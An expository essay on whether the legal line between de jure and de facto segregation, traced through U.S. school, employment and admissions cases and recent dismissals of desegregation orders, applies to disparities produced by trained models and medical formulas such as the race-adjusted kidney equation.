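# Whether the De Jure and De Facto Distinction Fits AI Discrimination

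## Segregation by law and segregation in fact

American courts sort racial separation, above all in public schools, into two categories. De jure segregation (Latin for "by law") is separation that government imposed on purpose, by statute or other official action. De facto segregation ("in fact") is separation that nobody has traced to deliberate official action. The category depends on how the separation arose, so two schools a mile apart that each have almost no white pupils can fall into different categories.

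A court that finds de jure segregation can order new attendance zones, busing and teacher reassignments, and can supervise the district until the remaining effects of the old policy, which lawyers call vestiges, are gone. If it finds only de facto segregation, it can usually order no remedy. Judges developed this distinction in cases about school boards and their maps, but the same question now arises for software. Computer models help decide who gets a loan, a job interview or a school place, and their results often differ by race although nobody programmed them to consider it.

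### The school cases

*Brown v. Board of Education* (1954) joined cases from Kansas, South Carolina, Virginia and Delaware. Kansas law let cities segregate schools by race, and the other three states' laws required it. The Supreme Court held unanimously that such segregation violates the Fourteenth Amendment's guarantee of equal protection, even where the buildings and the teachers' pay are equal. Because the segregation was written into state law, nobody had to investigate where it came from.

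It was harder to decide what a district had to do once its segregation statute was gone. In *Green v. County School Board of New Kent County* (1968), a Virginia board had let every family choose a school. After three years, 85 percent of the Black children were still in the Black school, and no white child had moved there. The Court held that a formerly segregated district has a duty to become "unitary", meaning one system without Black schools and white schools, and that offering a choice did not fulfill that duty.

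*Swann v. Charlotte-Mecklenburg Board of Education* (1971) settled how far a judge could go in desegregating schools. The North Carolina district had some 84,000 pupils, and about 14,000 Black children in the city of Charlotte attended schools that were all or almost all Black. The Court approved busing, the pairing of distant zones, and racial ratios as a starting point. But it held that the nature of the violation determines the scope of the remedy, and that without a violation a judge has no power to assign pupils by race.

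All of these were Southern or border districts where statutes required segregation or, in Kansas, permitted it. Denver had no such statute, and Colorado's constitution forbade classifying pupils by race. For that reason, the Supreme Court's decision in *Keyes v. School District No. 1, Denver, Colorado* (1973) gave the distinction its modern form. Parents sued in 1969, after a newly elected board majority rescinded three resolutions to desegregate the schools of Park Hill, in the northeast of the city. The trial judge found that for almost a decade the board had kept Black pupils there apart by building a small new school in the middle of a Black neighborhood, gerrymandering attendance zones, creating "optional" zones, and making excessive use of mobile classrooms. The affected schools held 37.69 percent of Denver's Black pupils. However, the judge required fresh proof of intent for each area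 of the city. He found too little for the core, called the situation there "more like de facto segregation", and concluded that he could not order desegregation there.

Justice William Brennan, writing for the majority, thought this was the wrong test. He wrote that de jure segregation differs from de facto segregation in the purpose or intent to segregate. Once plaintiffs prove that intent in a substantial part of a district, the board must show that it did not act from the same motive at the other segregated schools, and pointing to a neutral neighborhood-school policy is not enough. An act's age does not make it less intentional, but the Supreme Court allowed that the connection between old acts and present segregation may at some point become too "attenuated" to justify a judge's intervention.

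The presumption arguably mattered more than the definition. Often nobody can say for certain why a given school in a given year was 90 percent Black, and the presumption determines who loses in those cases. Denver's school board lost, and court-ordered busing continued there until 1995.

In *Milliken v. Bradley* (1974), the Supreme Court refused to extend a desegregation plan beyond Detroit's school district. The trial judge had found that officials segregated the city's schools. Nearly two-thirds of the city's pupils were Black, and he saw no way to integrate the schools within Detroit alone, so he included 53 suburban districts in the plan. The Court reversed 5–4 because nobody had proved that the suburban districts had committed a violation or that one district's violation had segregated another. Justice Potter Stewart added that Detroit's Black majority came from "unknown and perhaps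 unknowable" causes, such as migration, birth rates and private racial fears. But the trial judge had heard evidence on causes and found that government at every level, along with lenders and real-estate brokers, had helped segregate the region's housing. The appeals court did not rely on that finding, so the justices treated housing segregation as outside the case.

By *Freeman v. Pitts* (1992), the issue before the Supreme Court was how a desegregation remedy ends. DeKalb County, outside Atlanta, had been under a desegregation order since 1969. The Black share of its pupils then rose from under 6 percent to 47 percent by 1986. In the late 1970s alone, some 64,000 Black residents moved into the southern half of the county and 37,000 white residents moved out. By the mid-1980s, half of the Black pupils attended schools that were over 90 percent Black. The Court held that a judge may give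 up supervision in stages, and that a district has no duty to remedy imbalance that its own acts did not cause. Justice Anthony Kennedy, writing for five justices, said this included imbalance "caused by demographic factors", the Los Angeles Times (1992) reported. Private moves could therefore break the causal link between a district's past segregation and its present imbalance. *Keyes* had placed the risk on the school board when the history was unclear. *Freeman* did not overrule *Keyes*, but it made it much easier for a board to attribute imbalance to private moves.

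In *Parents Involved in Community Schools v. Seattle School District No. 1* (2007), the school boards wanted to integrate and parents sued to stop them. Seattle, which had never run legally segregated schools, used race as a tiebreaker for places in popular high schools. Jefferson County, Kentucky, which includes Louisville, kept guidelines for the racial make-up of its schools after a court released it from a desegregation decree in 2000. Five justices struck both plans down. Government may classify individuals by race to undo its own past segregation, but no court had ever ordered Seattle to desegregate, and Jefferson County was no longer under an order.

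The opinions disagree about the line itself:

- Chief Justice John Roberts, for four justices, treated the difference between state-made segregation and imbalance from other causes as central to the whole body of law. Where the state did not cause the imbalance, he saw nothing for race-based assignment to remedy.
- Justice Clarence Thomas went further and objected to the vocabulary. Racial imbalance is not segregation, he wrote, and it can result from innocent private decisions about where to live.
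- Kennedy supplied the fifth vote but conceded a good deal. To the person who suffers it, he wrote, bias deep in the social order can hurt as much as bias in a statute, and the boundary between public and private action is often blurred. He kept the distinction because it limits how far judges and officials may go in sorting people by race. He would still have let a board choose school sites and draw zones with race in mind, so long as it did not classify individual children.
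- Justice Stephen Breyer, for the four dissenters, answered that the distinction governs what the Constitution *requires* of a school board and was never meant to govern what it *permits*. He also doubted that the label could bear the weight. Seattle had desegregated partly to settle complaints that its board had segregated on purpose, so no court ever ruled on them. Was its segregation de facto merely because the city gave in early?

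### Objections to the line, and the replies

The best-known attack on the distinction is Justice Lewis Powell's separate opinion in *Keyes v. School Dist. No. 1, Denver*. Powell, who had chaired the school board in Richmond, Virginia, began by noting that this was the first such case from a major city outside the South. He thought the distinction treated the regions unfairly. By 1971 about 44 percent of Black pupils in the South attended majority-white schools, against about 28 percent in the North and West, yet only the South faced legal pressure to desegregate. vLex's *Keyes v. School District No. 1 413 U.S. 189 (1973)* summarizes his view that *Swann*, the Charlotte case, had in effect already made boards remedy more than the segregation they had deliberately caused. Charlotte's housing patterns looked much like Denver's. He also expected that searching for the motives of board members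 over many years would give capricious results. He proposed a single national rule that would require the board of any district with substantially segregated schools to show that it was running a genuinely integrated system. Because he also disliked long-distance busing, his approach would have imposed a broader duty than Brennan's but a milder remedy.

Justice William O. Douglas joined Brennan's opinion but agreed with Powell that the Supreme Court should not distinguish between de jure and de facto segregation in schools. School boards are state agencies that draw attendance lines and choose school sites, and the neighborhoods inside those lines often owed their racial makeup to court-enforced covenants and publicly funded housing.

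In *The Color of Law* (2017), the historian Richard Rothstein argues that America's "de facto" residential segregation is mostly de jure. Cities passed racial zoning ordinances. Federal and local agencies built segregated public housing, sometimes in neighborhoods that had been mixed. The Federal Housing Administration backed whole suburbs on condition that builders not sell to Black families, and it refused to insure loans in or near Black districts, a practice known as redlining. Courts enforced covenants against Black buyers until 1948. Rothstein accepts Roberts's rule that government must remedy only what government did, but says Roberts has the facts wrong.

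Part of the reply is that Black residents' separation in Northern cities was already rising steeply before the federal housing agencies opened in the 1930s, so private hostility caused a large share of it. Rothstein's side can answer that zoning ordinances and court-enforced covenants were also official acts and predated the agencies. The more serious difficulty is that neither answer establishes what percentage of the separation government caused. In *Freeman*, Justice Antonin Scalia wrote that public and private causes had blended so thoroughly that any estimate of what schools would look like without one of them is guesswork, and that whoever carries the burden of proof will therefore nearly always lose. He meant this as a reason to stop presuming that old violations explain present schools. It supports Powell's position equally well, because an inquiry that courts cannot carry out is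 a poor basis for a constitutional duty.

The school board that a parent sues in 1998 is also not the agency that segregated the suburb in 1948, and *Swann* expressly left open whether a school desegregation decree could ever remedy other agencies' discrimination. So Rothstein may well be right about the history without that history supporting a lawsuit against the school board. The history can also stay in dispute after a case is decided. Amsterdam's *Toward the Resegregation of Southern Schools*, whose subtitle includes the phrase "historical erasure", re-examines the history behind *Freeman*, which depended partly on whether school officials were responsible for the segregation that developed as Black families settled in the county.

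### The old orders in 2025 and 2026

Dozens of desegregation orders from the 1960s and 1970s were still in force when the second Trump administration set about ending them. Civil rights lawyers were still using some of them, Newsday reported. In 2020, they invoked one in Leeds, Alabama, after the district stopped serving school meals during the pandemic, and the district resumed the meals. In 2024, they invoked another in Louisiana over a mostly Black elementary school near a petrochemical plant, and the school board closed the school.

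A district ordinarily gets out of a desegregation order by proving to a judge that it has achieved unitary status. In the federal circuit that covers Louisiana, Mississippi and Texas, it must show that it has complied in good faith for at least three years and has eliminated the vestiges of de jure segregation "to the extent practicable". Some districts have obtained unitary status. A court declared Dyersburg, Tennessee, unitary in February 2026, before the Justice Department closed its file, and in July the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Mississippi granted the same status in *Adams v. Rankin County School District* (2026), a suit that dates from 1967.

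Other districts have sought to end their cases by agreement, without a court finding that they had dismantled their old systems and reached "unitary status." In spring 2025, the Justice Department dropped its case against Plaquemines Parish (Axios, *DOJ drops decades-old desegregation school case in Louisiana*, 2025). The parties agreed to the dismissal, and the judge in the case had been dead for decades (Education Week, 2025). When the department and the school board tried the same approach in Concordia Parish, the district judge refused and offered a hearing on whether the district had dismantled its old system. In July 2026, a divided appeals court overruled him. Judge Don Willett held in *Smith v. School Board of Concordia Parish* (2026) that under the federal rules of procedure, a dismissal signed by every remaining party ends a case at once, without a judge's approval or a finding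 of unitary status. Judge Carl Stewart dissented, arguing that the board could have waited for the hearing and appealed afterwards.

Concordia shows why the procedure matters. Black families in the town of Ferriday sued in 1965 for access to white schools, and many white families left as the schools integrated. According to ABC News' *Federal appeals court ends a decades-old school desegregation order in Louisiana* (2026), Ferriday is still mostly Black and poor, while neighboring Vidalia is mostly white and collects tax from a hydroelectric plant. No court has decided whether that separation is a vestige or the result of private choice of the kind *Freeman* excused. With the case over, it counts as de facto more or less by default. Willett pointed out that families may bring new suits, but they would presumably have to prove a violation from the beginning, about sixty years after the first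 suit.

On September 24, 2026, the Justice Department (2026) announced the dismissal of more than fifty school desegregation cases and said that it seeks dismissal only after concluding, case by case, that a district is unitary. A watchdog group counted at least 18 cases in which the department had not first asked a court to check, according to CBS News' *Justice Department terminates some school desegregation cases without asking court to ensure* (2026). The Louisiana parishes of DeSoto, Bossier and Bienville also left oversight in 2026. State officials there argue that the districts stopped discriminating long ago and that supervision costs money and weakens local control. Civil rights groups point to persistent racial disparities (Education Week, 2026). Modan and Himmel (2026), in *DOJ lands desegregation order dismissals even where segregation remains*, found that about half of nearly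 sixty dismissed cases cover areas that are more segregated now than three decades ago. That does not show that the old violations are the cause, and segregation has grown elsewhere too. K-12 Dive cites research that found Black-white segregation had risen 64 percent since 1988 in the hundred largest districts, and an older study that found gradual increases in more than 200 districts after their release from oversight.

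Some cases are still active. In St. Mary Parish, Louisiana, new plaintiffs revived a 1965 suit in 2019, and Judge Jerry Smith (2026) dismissed the school board's early appeal in *Navy v. School Board of St. Mary Parish*.

### Purpose, effect and the civil rights statutes

The school cases apply a wider constitutional rule. In *Washington v. Davis* (1976), Black applicants to the District of Columbia police challenged a written test of verbal ability that Black applicants failed at roughly four times the rate of white applicants. The Supreme Court held that plaintiffs must prove a discriminatory purpose, and it cited *Keyes* as an instance of the same principle. A disparity can be evidence of that purpose, but it does not violate the Constitution by itself. The Court worried that a looser rule would put many tax, licensing and welfare laws in doubt because they burden the poor more heavily.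 Three years later, in a case about a Massachusetts hiring preference for veterans, nearly all of them men, the Court explained that officials act with a discriminatory purpose only if they choose a policy because of its effect on a group, and that knowing about the effect and going ahead anyway is not enough.

The equal protection guarantee also binds only government, so a private bank or employer cannot violate it. Congress filled much of that gap with the Civil Rights Act of 1964 (for employers and anyone who takes federal money), the Fair Housing Act of 1968, and the Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974. There are two main ways to discriminate under these laws.

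*Disparate treatment* means treating people differently because of a protected trait such as race or sex, whether through a hidden motive or an open rule, even a well-meant one. *Disparate impact* means using a neutral practice that harms one protected group more and lacks sufficient justification, whatever the motive. The Supreme Court recognized disparate impact claims in employment in *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971). Suppose a warehouse hires only people who can lift 100 pounds. Women who were turned away must first show, usually with statistics, that this particular test excludes women at a markedly higher rate. The company must then show that the test is related to the job and that the business needs it. If the company succeeds, the women can still win by identifying a less harmful alternative that serves the business as well, such as a hoist or a 50-pound test, which the company refuses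 to adopt.

The reach of disparate impact depends on the statute and on who is in office. Since 2001, private plaintiffs have been unable to sue for it under the part of the 1964 Act that covers federal funds, which left enforcement in schools to federal agencies. *Trump administration moves to limit fixes for systemic racism in schools* (Ma, 2026) reports that in summer 2026 the Education Department rescinded its rule on comparing outcomes across races. Department officials consider such comparisons a form of racial discrimination, saying they push schools to discipline pupils differently by race.

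The distinction between de jure and de facto segregation does not match the one between disparate treatment and disparate impact. De jure segregation requires a government actor, so a private landlord who turns away Black tenants commits disparate treatment but not de jure segregation. De facto segregation is a condition that can exist without a culprit or a particular practice, whereas disparate impact is a legal claim against someone for a practice that the plaintiff can name and the defendant cannot justify. The same unequal result may therefore have a remedy under a statute but none under the Constitution. A present-day rule that is neutral on its face can also count as part of de jure segregation if a court traces it to the old system, though anyone looking at the rule alone would call it a matter of disparate impact. A remedy for de facto segregation can itself be disparate treatment,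 as when Seattle's tiebreaker responded to de facto separation by treating students differently by race.

### How a model is trained, and where a disparity can enter

A model of the kind at issue here is a formula, and in most cases a computer has set the numbers in it by working through past records. Imagine a school district that wants to predict which eleven-year-olds will pass an advanced mathematics course. It collects the records of earlier pupils, the training data. Each record has some inputs (grades, test scores, attendance, home postcode) and a label, the quantity that the model should learn to predict, here whether the pupil passed. The simplest model multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results to get a score. The weights start out arbitrary. The computer scores every past pupil, compares the scores with the labels, nudges each weight in the direction that shrinks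 the average error, and repeats this until the error stops falling. In symbols, it looks for the weights *w* that minimize

(1/*n*) Σ *L*(*f*(*x*ᵢ; *w*), *y*ᵢ),

where *x*ᵢ stands for the inputs of pupil *i*, *y*ᵢ for the label, *f* for the model's score, *L* for the penalty on a wrong prediction, and *n* for the number of pupils. The developers then test the result on records that they had held back. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, have billions of weights or more, and their first label is simply the next word in a text, but the procedure is the same in outline. Further training, often with people's ratings of the answers, then shapes how they respond.

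That procedure does not account for why an input predicts a label. If pupils from one postcode passed less often because their primary school never taught fractions properly, the procedure gives the postcode a negative weight, which also lowers the score of a gifted child who moves there.

A disparity can enter such a system at several points, some of which resemble an official decision more than others. A written rule is the clearest case. If the district adds ten points for one race, or reserves places for the siblings of former pupils, someone wrote that rule and a court can ask why. The choice of inputs is a less clear case. Removing race from the inputs does little if the postcode stays, because in a segregated town the postcode is a proxy for race. Someone chose to include it, but perhaps only because it made the predictions more accurate, which is not a discriminatory purpose under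 *Davis*.

The developers also choose the label, a choice that is easy to overlook. "Passed the course" stands in for "can learn the mathematics". If the developers used teachers' recommendations instead, the model would learn to predict whom teachers recommend, including the teachers' mistakes. The training data can also reflect past segregation. If the board once placed the advanced course only in schools on the white side of town, the records contain few Black pupils, and the model's predictions for Black children are likely to be less reliable. An old official act may therefore affect the results of a new neutral formula. This is the vestige problem of the school cases, made harder because the developers may never have heard of the old policy.

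The last stage is deployment, when people use the finished model in a particular place. The district decides what score a child needs to get a seat. Counselors may override a low score for a child whose parents call, but not for one whose parents work nights. The classroom could then end up divided even if the formula is the same for everyone.

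## Neutral rules that carried old segregation forward

Before anyone fitted models to old records, American institutions used other neutral rules that passed on the effects of segregation, such as literacy tests, seniority lists and minimum scores for college admission. The Supreme Court decided five cases about such rules between 1969 and 1992. These cases are the closest legal precedents for a formula that treats everyone alike but works on people or records shaped by earlier segregation.

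### Tests that measured segregated schooling

North Carolina required voters to be able to read and write any section of the state constitution in English. In 1959, the Supreme Court unanimously upheld this test against a challenge by a voter who, according to an Oxford University Press case summary, did not claim that officials had administered it with racial bias. In *Gaston County v. United States* (1969), the Court refused to let a North Carolina county resume the test, even though it accepted that the county had administered the test fairly.

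The Voting Rights Act of 1965 automatically suspended literacy tests in any state or county that had one in November 1964 and where fewer than half of voting-age residents were registered or fewer than half voted in that year's presidential election. A county could reinstate its test only by suing the federal government and proving that, over the previous five years, the test had had neither the purpose nor the effect of denying the vote because of race. A discriminatory effect was therefore enough to defeat the county's suit, even without discriminatory intent.

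The government argued that the county's own schools were the reason the test had this effect. Between 1908 and 1929, when nearly half of the people who could now vote were of school age, the county paid Black teachers between a fifth and a half of what it paid white teachers. In 1919, 98 percent of the white teachers but only 5 percent of the Black teachers qualified for a regular state certificate. Many Black children learned in one-room wooden schoolhouses without desks. The county's only rebuttal came from a Black high school principal, who testified that its schools could have taught any Black child to read well enough to pass. The trial court found him unpersuasive, partly because he had arrived in 1932, well after almost half of the county's Black adults had been of school age. Justice John Harlan concluded for the Supreme Court that impartial testing "would serve only to perpetuate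 these inequities in a different form."

The link to past segregation could be fairly loose. The Court inferred that children in worse schools would reach any given level of literacy less often, without anyone tracing a particular voter's failure to a particular school. It thought it did not matter legally if some adults had attended segregated schools in other counties or states. A county could still win by showing that its segregated schools had no appreciable effect on adults' ability to pass the test. The Court left open what would happen if literacy differed by race for reasons no government was responsible for. The remedy was also modest, since it just kept the test suspended.

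One of the trial judges objected that every Southern state had run segregated schools, so on this reasoning none could ever reinstate a literacy test. An opinion in *Virginia v. U. S.* (1975) contains a broader version of the objection. Virginia's Black registration rate had been 10 percent lower than its white rate, but the national gap was 11.5 percent, and the after-effects of segregated schooling were not unique to Virginia. This seems right as far as it goes, because people take their schooling with them when they move, so the argument from *Gaston County* could apply to almost any written test in the country. For voting, Congress removed the difficulty by banning literacy tests nationwide, temporarily in 1970 and permanently in 1975.

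Employers still used tests, however. The defendant in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971) was a private company that had never run a school. Duke Power's Dan River plant in North Carolina had 95 employees, 14 of them Black. Until the employment provisions of the Civil Rights Act took effect on July 2, 1965, the company let Black employees work only in the Labor Department, where the best-paid job paid less than the worst-paid job in any other department. When it dropped that policy, it began to require a high school diploma for transfers out of Labor. On the day those provisions took effect, it also began to require new employees outside Labor to pass two aptitude tests. About half of all high school graduates would miss the pass marks.

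In the 1960 census, 34 percent of white men in North Carolina had finished high school, compared with 12 percent of Black men. The Court took its test figures from another employer's case, in which 58 percent of white test-takers and 6 percent of Black test-takers passed a set of tests that included the two at issue. Neither pair of figures described the people who wanted jobs at Dan River, but the appeals court had already agreed that white employees did far better on the company's requirements.

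The lower courts found that Duke Power had no discriminatory purpose, and the company even paid two-thirds of the tuition for employees who wanted to finish high school. The Supreme Court held without dissent, in an opinion by Chief Justice Warren Burger, that good intentions did not make the requirements lawful. Once the employees had shown the racial gap, the company had to show that the requirements were related to the job, and it could not. It had adopted them without studying whether they predicted performance, and employees who had neither a diploma nor test scores were doing well in the departments concerned. The company had to stop using the requirements unless it could show that they measured ability to do the work, but it did not have to hire anyone merely because he had gone to a bad school.

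Burger cited *Gaston County* and attributed the gap in results to segregated schools. But the employees did not have to prove what caused the gap, and under the rule that grew out of *Griggs* they could have won even if the cause had been poverty or migration. The history mattered more to another part of the opinion, where Burger wrote that an employer may not keep a neutral practice that operates to "freeze" the results of earlier job discrimination. That passage would seem to forbid many practices, including most seniority systems in formerly all-white workplaces.

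### Seniority, pay and clubs

The Court considered such a system in *Teamsters v. United States* (1977). In March 1971, a national trucking company had 1,828 long-distance drivers, of whom 8 were Black and 5 had Spanish surnames. Most of its minority employees held lower-paid local driving or servicing jobs. Under the company's contract with the Teamsters union, a long-distance driver's priority in choosing routes and avoiding layoffs depended on how long he had held that job. If the company had assigned a qualified Black driver to local work in 1958 because of his race and let him transfer in 1971, he would have ranked permanently below every white long-distance driver hired in between.

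Justice Potter Stewart accepted this account of cause and effect. He wrote that the system would seem to be unlawful under *Griggs* without an exception in the Civil Rights Act. That exception, Section 703(h), protects a "bona fide" seniority system unless the differences in how it treats workers result from an intention to discriminate. Opponents of the 1964 bill had warned that it would destroy existing seniority rights, and its sponsors had promised that it would not, even where white workers owed their seniority to discrimination. Federal appeals courts had widely read the exception more narrowly, but Stewart held that Congress meant what the sponsors had promised. The system applied to everyone, most of the local workers it discouraged from transferring were white, and the government conceded that nobody had designed it to discriminate.

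The company still lost. The government had to prove that discrimination was the company's regular practice, and it did so with the hiring figures and testimony about more than forty incidents. Any minority applicant whom the company had rejected for long-distance work since the Act took effect would then get relief unless the company showed a lawful reason. Relief could include seniority backdated no earlier than July 2, 1965. Because of the statutory exception, employees who had suffered discrimination only before that date got nothing, even though past exclusion and present disadvantage were very closely connected, involving the same employer, the same jobs and often the same people.

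Later decisions widened the protection for seniority systems. In *California Brewers Association v. Bryant* (1980), the Supreme Court treated a 45-week work requirement for permanent status as part of a seniority system, and distinguished it from criteria such as educational standards and aptitude tests. In *American Tobacco v. Patterson* (1982), the Court held that the exception also covers seniority systems adopted after the Act. An employer that selects by diploma may therefore have to justify a racial gap in the results, while one that ranks by length of service usually does not, even though past discrimination may explain both gaps equally well.

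The Supreme Court reached a different result on pay in *Bazemore v. Friday* (1986). Until August 1965, the North Carolina Agricultural Extension Service, a state agency that teaches farming and household skills, had a white branch and a "Negro branch" and paid its Black staff less. It then merged the branches but never fully closed the pay gap. The Civil Rights Act began to cover public employers in March 1972, and an appeals court held that the Service had no duty to remove pay differences that began before then. All nine justices disagreed. Justice William Brennan wrote that every weekly paycheck that gives a Black employee less than a similarly situated white employee is a wrong in its own right, however old the pattern.

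A pay gap can outlast the people who created it, even if no one intends it to. If one employee earns $5,000 and another earns $6,000, giving both the same 5 percent raise widens the gap from $1,000 to $1,050.

The Black employees had to show that discrimination was more likely than not. They relied on multiple regression, which fits weights to past records much as training a simple model does, but they used it to detect discrimination. Among employees with the same job title, education and length of service, the average Black employee earned $331 a year less than the average white employee in 1974 and $395 less in 1975. The Service's own expert found a gap of $384 for 1975, and $475 when he accounted for performance rankings, though a fifth of the data was then missing. By 1981, the gap was smaller and no longer statistically significant. The Court held that a regression can be good evidence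 even if it leaves out some factors that affect pay, and sent the case back for the appeals court to weigh all the evidence again.

Employees who had worked under the segregated system had to show only that the old pay difference had continued, while those who joined after the merger had to show a new one. Brennan distinguished the seniority cases on the ground that the Extension Service was still paying Black employees less for the same work, whereas an employer that now decides everything fairly may leave old seniority alone. This distinction is weaker than it sounds, because the Black truck driver also lost something every week, when white colleagues who were no better qualified chose the good routes first. The main difference is that Congress wrote an exception for seniority systems but not for inherited pay gaps.

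*Bazemore* also concerned the Service's youth clubs (the 4-H clubs) and homemaker clubs, which it had kept segregated until 1965 and then opened to everyone. Racially mixed communities had 892 single-race 4-H clubs in 1972 and 880 in 1980. Five justices saw nothing to remedy. *Green*, the Virginia case, had held that letting families choose a school was not enough. Justice Byron White wrote that it did not apply to the clubs because nobody has to join a club and the Service had no power to assign members. The plaintiffs needed evidence of discrimination after 1965, and they had none that the trial judge accepted. Brennan, now writing for four dissenters, replied that the Service had created the single-race clubs. He also cited a federal regulation that required it to take "affirmative action to overcome the effects of prior discrimination."

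### Mississippi's admission scores

In *United States v. Fordice* (1992), the Supreme Court judged a numerical admissions rule largely by its origin. Mississippi had founded five of its public universities for white students and three for Black students. The University of Mississippi admitted its first Black student in 1962, under a court order. The next year, it and two other white universities began to require a score of at least 15 on the ACT, a national college admission test. The average score was then 18 for white students and 7 for Black students.

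By the time of the trial in 1987, the state's minimum scores were as follows.

| University | Founded for | Role since 1981 | ACT score for automatic admission |
|---|---|---|---|
| University of Mississippi, Mississippi State, Southern Mississippi | White students | Comprehensive | 15 |
| Delta State | White students | Regional | 15 |
| Mississippi University for Women | White students | Regional | 18, unless the applicant had a 3.0 grade average |
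| Jackson State | Black students | Urban | 13 |
| Alcorn State, Mississippi Valley State | Black students | Regional | 13 |

A student who scored 14 could go straight to any of the three historically Black universities. With some exceptions, she could attend the five historically white ones only by transferring from a junior college. In 1985, 72 percent of white high school seniors scored 15 or more, compared with less than 30 percent of Black seniors. More than 99 percent of the state's white university students attended the historically white universities, and 71 percent of its Black students attended the historically Black ones.

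The lower courts thought Mississippi had done enough by adopting race-neutral policies and letting students choose where to enroll. White, writing for eight justices, held that it had not. A state must eliminate a policy that is traceable to its legally segregated system and still has segregative effects, if the policy lacks a sound educational justification and can practicably be eliminated. The state must prove that it has dismantled the old system, and nobody has to prove that its present officials want to discriminate.

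The 15-point minimum dated from 1963, and the trial court had recognized its "discriminatory taint." Mississippi pointed out that its trustees had reconsidered admissions in the 1970s because too many students were arriving unprepared. White answered that a justification adopted midway did not make the policy any less suspect. The trial court had also found that the universities turned away very few Black applicants, if any, for low scores. White thought this overlooked students who saw the published minimum and never applied.

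He then looked for an educational reason. Different roles might justify different minimums, but Delta State, the women's university, Alcorn State and Mississippi Valley State all had the same regional role, with minimums of 15, 18, 13 and 13. The state also had not shown that it needed to ignore high school grades and rely on the ACT alone. It had reasonable concerns about grade inflation and about comparing grades from very different schools, but the organization that runs the ACT advised against using the score alone, and considering grades would have narrowed the racial gap. About 44 percent of white seniors and 30.5 percent of Black seniors had at least a 3.0 average, so white seniors were about 1.4 times as likely as Black seniors to have a 3.0, compared with at least 2.4 times as likely to score 15 or higher on the ACT.

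The Court required Mississippi to justify such policies or eliminate them, and sent the case back to the lower courts. Those courts also had to examine duplicate degree programs, the roles the state had assigned to its universities in 1981, and whether it needed all eight of them. The Court ruled out assigning students to campuses, and it refused to order more money for the historically Black universities merely to keep them Black by private choice. The universities were still racially identifiable when the case next reached the appeals court, in *Ayers v. Fordice*.

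Justice Antonin Scalia wrote separately that he had "not the slightest idea" how to apply the new test. He also thought it contradicted *Bazemore*, since people choose a university as freely as they choose a club. White, who had written both opinions, replied that the justices in *Bazemore* had first made sure that the state played no part in the choice. He had relied there on a finding that membership was voluntary, but he had not examined whether practices left over from before 1965 still influenced it, an inquiry he now required for universities. Although the justices disagreed about almost everything else in the system, all nine agreed that Mississippi had to answer for its numerical rule on ACT scores. Scalia agreed because the state had adopted the test to keep Black students out.

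### Between de jure and de facto

Suppose two states require an ACT score of 15 for university admission, with the same racial gap in scores and no racial motive among current officials. The states differ only in the origin of the rule. The first adopted it in 1963 to exclude Black students, while the second never ran segregated universities and adopted it in 1990 to reduce dropouts. Under *Fordice*, the first state must justify its rule or drop it. Under *Washington v. Davis*, a constitutional challenge to the second state's rule fails without proof of a discriminatory purpose.

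The first state's rule fits neither of the usual categories. Nobody now uses it to separate students on purpose, so it is not de jure segregation in the way a segregation statute is. But its effects are not merely de facto, because they trace back to deliberate official action. The rule is neutral, and its traceable legal history takes the place of proof of present intent.

For a trained model, it matters whether segregation shaped the rule itself or the people to whom the rule applies. Mississippi's minimum score was a product of the segregated system. In *Gaston County*, the Court based its decision on the voters' schooling, not the origin of the literacy test. A new model is usually more like the test in *Gaston County*, because its developers fit a new formula to records of people whom segregation affected, and this makes *Fordice* harder to use against it. Justice Clarence Thomas, concurring,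 described the *Fordice* test as covering policies that began during the era of legal segregation, and the Court required plaintiffs to connect present effects to a policy rooted in that era. *Fordice* might cover a university that put its old minimum score into new software, but it probably would not cover a formula connected to segregation only through its training data. People harmed by such a formula would probably need a statute, as the plaintiffs in *Griggs* did.

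The Court has not treated this middle category consistently. In *Gaston County*, it relied on only a general inference from bad schools to low literacy, and the county lost. In *Teamsters*, the connection was direct and largely undisputed, yet the seniority system survived. The statutes explain part of this difference, because Congress put the burden on counties in the Voting Rights Act and protected seniority in the Civil Rights Act. But they do not explain why the Court, applying the Constitution, required more of Mississippi's universities than of North Carolina's clubs, which were also state-supported, voluntary and formerly segregated. It is also unclear why students' choices did not break the link to past segregation in *Fordice* when families' moves could break it in *Freeman v. Pitts*, decided three months earlier.

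The results fit better with who made the present decision and who would be burdened by changing it. The institutions that lost were still deciding for themselves whom to register, hire, pay or admit. By contrast, the seniority system protected other workers' expectations, and the clubs depended on members' choices. By that standard, a lender or employer that uses a model to make its own decisions looks more like Duke Power than like the clubs. Tracing the model's decisions to an old policy would be harder, though. Mississippi's rule was a single number with a known date and purpose, while a model may spread an old policy's influence over hundreds of weights that no one chose individually. As in *Keyes*, the outcome would depend heavily on which side has to prove the connection.

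## Two medical formulas, one that names race and one that does not

Two formulas from American health care show how much it matters whether anyone can identify the rule behind a disparity. One estimated how well a patient's kidneys worked and multiplied the result by 1.159 if the patient was Black. The other scored patients to select them for extra care. It did not use race, but Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score.

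### The race multiplier

Kidneys filter waste from the blood. Doctors describe how well they do it by the glomerular filtration rate (GFR), in milliliters per minute for a body of standard size. Measuring it directly takes an injected tracer and repeated samples, so doctors usually estimate it from creatinine, a waste product of muscle that builds up in the blood as the kidneys fail. In 2009, a research group called the Chronic Kidney Disease Epidemiology Collaboration (CKD-EPI) published an equation that doctors in many countries adopted:

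eGFR = 141 × min(*S*/κ, 1)ᵅ × max(*S*/κ, 1)⁻¹·²⁰⁹ × 0.993ᵃᵍᵉ × 1.018 (if female) × 1.159 (if Black)

Here eGFR is the estimated rate and *S* is the creatinine level in milligrams per deciliter. κ is 0.9 for men and 0.7 for women, and α is −0.411 for men and −0.329 for women. "Min" and "max" mean the smaller and the larger of the two values in the parentheses, so the "min" term is 1 for anyone with creatinine above κ.

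Suppose a 50-year-old man has a creatinine level of 3.4. Dividing that by 0.9 gives 3.78, which becomes 0.2005 when raised to the power −1.209. The age term is 0.704. Multiplying 141 by 0.2005 and 0.704 gives a score of 19.9. If the man is Black, the last step raises his score to 23.1.

That difference matters because of a cutoff in the kidney transplant rules, as a federal judge described them in *Welch v. United Network for Organ Sharing*. An adult on the national waiting list starts earning waiting time when his score is 20 or lower, or when he begins dialysis. Each day earns 1/365 of a point, and waiting time is the main factor in ranking candidates for a compatible kidney. A white man with this blood test result could start earning time at once, while a Black man with the same result would have to get sicker first.

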